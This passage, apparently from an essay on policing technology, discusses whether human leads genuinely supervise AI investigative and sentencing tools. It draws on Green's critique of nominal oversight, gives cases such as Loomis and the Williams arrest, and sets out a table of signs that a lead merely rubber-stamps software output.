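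In Green's best example, a 2016 case, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult a computer-generated score for how likely a defendant was to reoffend, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence. A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so its quality matters a great deal.

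Police technology companies similarly say that a product finds what people miss but leaves every decision to the detective. Both claims can be true of a search tool. But if detectives follow the tool's suggestions, it has influenced the investigation, even if they made every decision themselves.

Like Elish, Green thinks the blame then falls on the people who operate a tool instead of the people who chose it. After Robert Williams's arrest, Detroit's police chief said facial recognition hadn't failed and blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". He had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time when used alone. He was right about the investigation, but the department's leaders gave detectives that system.

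There are good objections to the first step. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. But a detective who doubts that a message contains a threat can open it and read it. When output links to its source, supervision is often much easier than the original task, so Bainbridge's irony mostly doesn't apply. It still applies to what the software left out, and to suggestions such as a list of suspects. People also don't always fail at oversight. Green cites a study of an American child-protection tool in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

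The second step is harder to answer because it would apply even if detectives were excellent supervisors. A perfect check on a face search would prevent wrongful arrests, but it would not satisfy a public that objected to police searching everyone's licence photographs. Better supervision would make that objection harder to press, though people who consider the searches legitimate won't see this as a problem.

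Green would keep the human, but he proposes that an agency first explain in writing why the tool suits the decision and show by experiment that its staff can supervise it. A public body would then approve or reject the plan, as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, does for surveillance technology. Councillors can also approve plans without proper scrutiny, but they would at least have test results to consult.

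PoliceAI's pilots could provide such results. Jones promised "high-quality technical assessments of how well the AI performs". Green's argument suggests that the pilots should also assess how well officers perform with it, since chiefs can infer little from a model being right 95% of the time about whether an SIO will notice when it is wrong.

### Signs of a nominal lead

A force can look for five signs that its human leads no longer direct investigations, without waiting for a wrongful arrest. Each sign can also have an innocent explanation.

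| Sign | Worrying pattern | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | The lead accepts every output for months | The outputs were right |
| Time per review | Approval takes seconds, however long the output | A colleague had already checked it |
| Source material opened | The lead approves summaries without opening the messages they cite | A detective read them and reported back |
| Questions the lead originated | Almost every line of enquiry began as a software suggestion | The crime follows a standard pattern, like many online frauds |
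| Explaining the case without the tool | The lead can't say why the team dropped a suspect | The lead took over yesterday |

Software can already record much of what the first three require. Cellebrite says Genesis logs every query and action with the user's identity and the time, and Longeye also keeps an audit trail. For the fourth, the SIO could note the source of each new line of enquiry in the decision log with a word or two, such as "neighbour", "own idea" or "software".

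An override rate means little unless the force knows how often the tool is wrong. Suppose tests show that 2% of its outputs contain a serious error, independently of one another. A lead who reviewed 200 outputs and rejected none would almost certainly have missed something, because the chance that all 200 were right is below 2%. If the lead rejected 40, far more than the four or so errors expected, the tool might be doing worse on real cases than in the tests, or the lead might be rejecting good work. Green notes that American judges often override recommendations to release defendants, and that their overrides tend to make decisions worse. Setting a target for overrides would therefore be a mistake.

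Leads who know that someone is counting the files they open will open more, perhaps without reading them. The counts are more useful as a reason for a supervisor to talk with the lead than as evidence in a disciplinary case.

The ability to explain the case is the hardest sign to fake, and it matters in court. Aramis Ayala, a former chief prosecutor in Florida, told The Washington Post that a detective has to be able to testify about AI findings because lawyers can't cross-examine the software. In her view, detectives who can't verify those findings independently risk perjuring themselves. But a defence lawyer may never learn that police used AI. Cunningham said her city's police have to disclose when AI helped write a report, but probably not when they used a tool like Longeye.

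The force can question the SIO first, at an early review like Police Scotland's. The reviewer could spend ten minutes with the SIO while the software is closed. In the staircase case, the reviewer might ask for the best reason to think that nobody killed the man. An SIO who replies that a neighbour had seen the man unsteady for weeks, and that nobody has yet spoken to his doctor, is leading the investigation, even if software found the neighbour.
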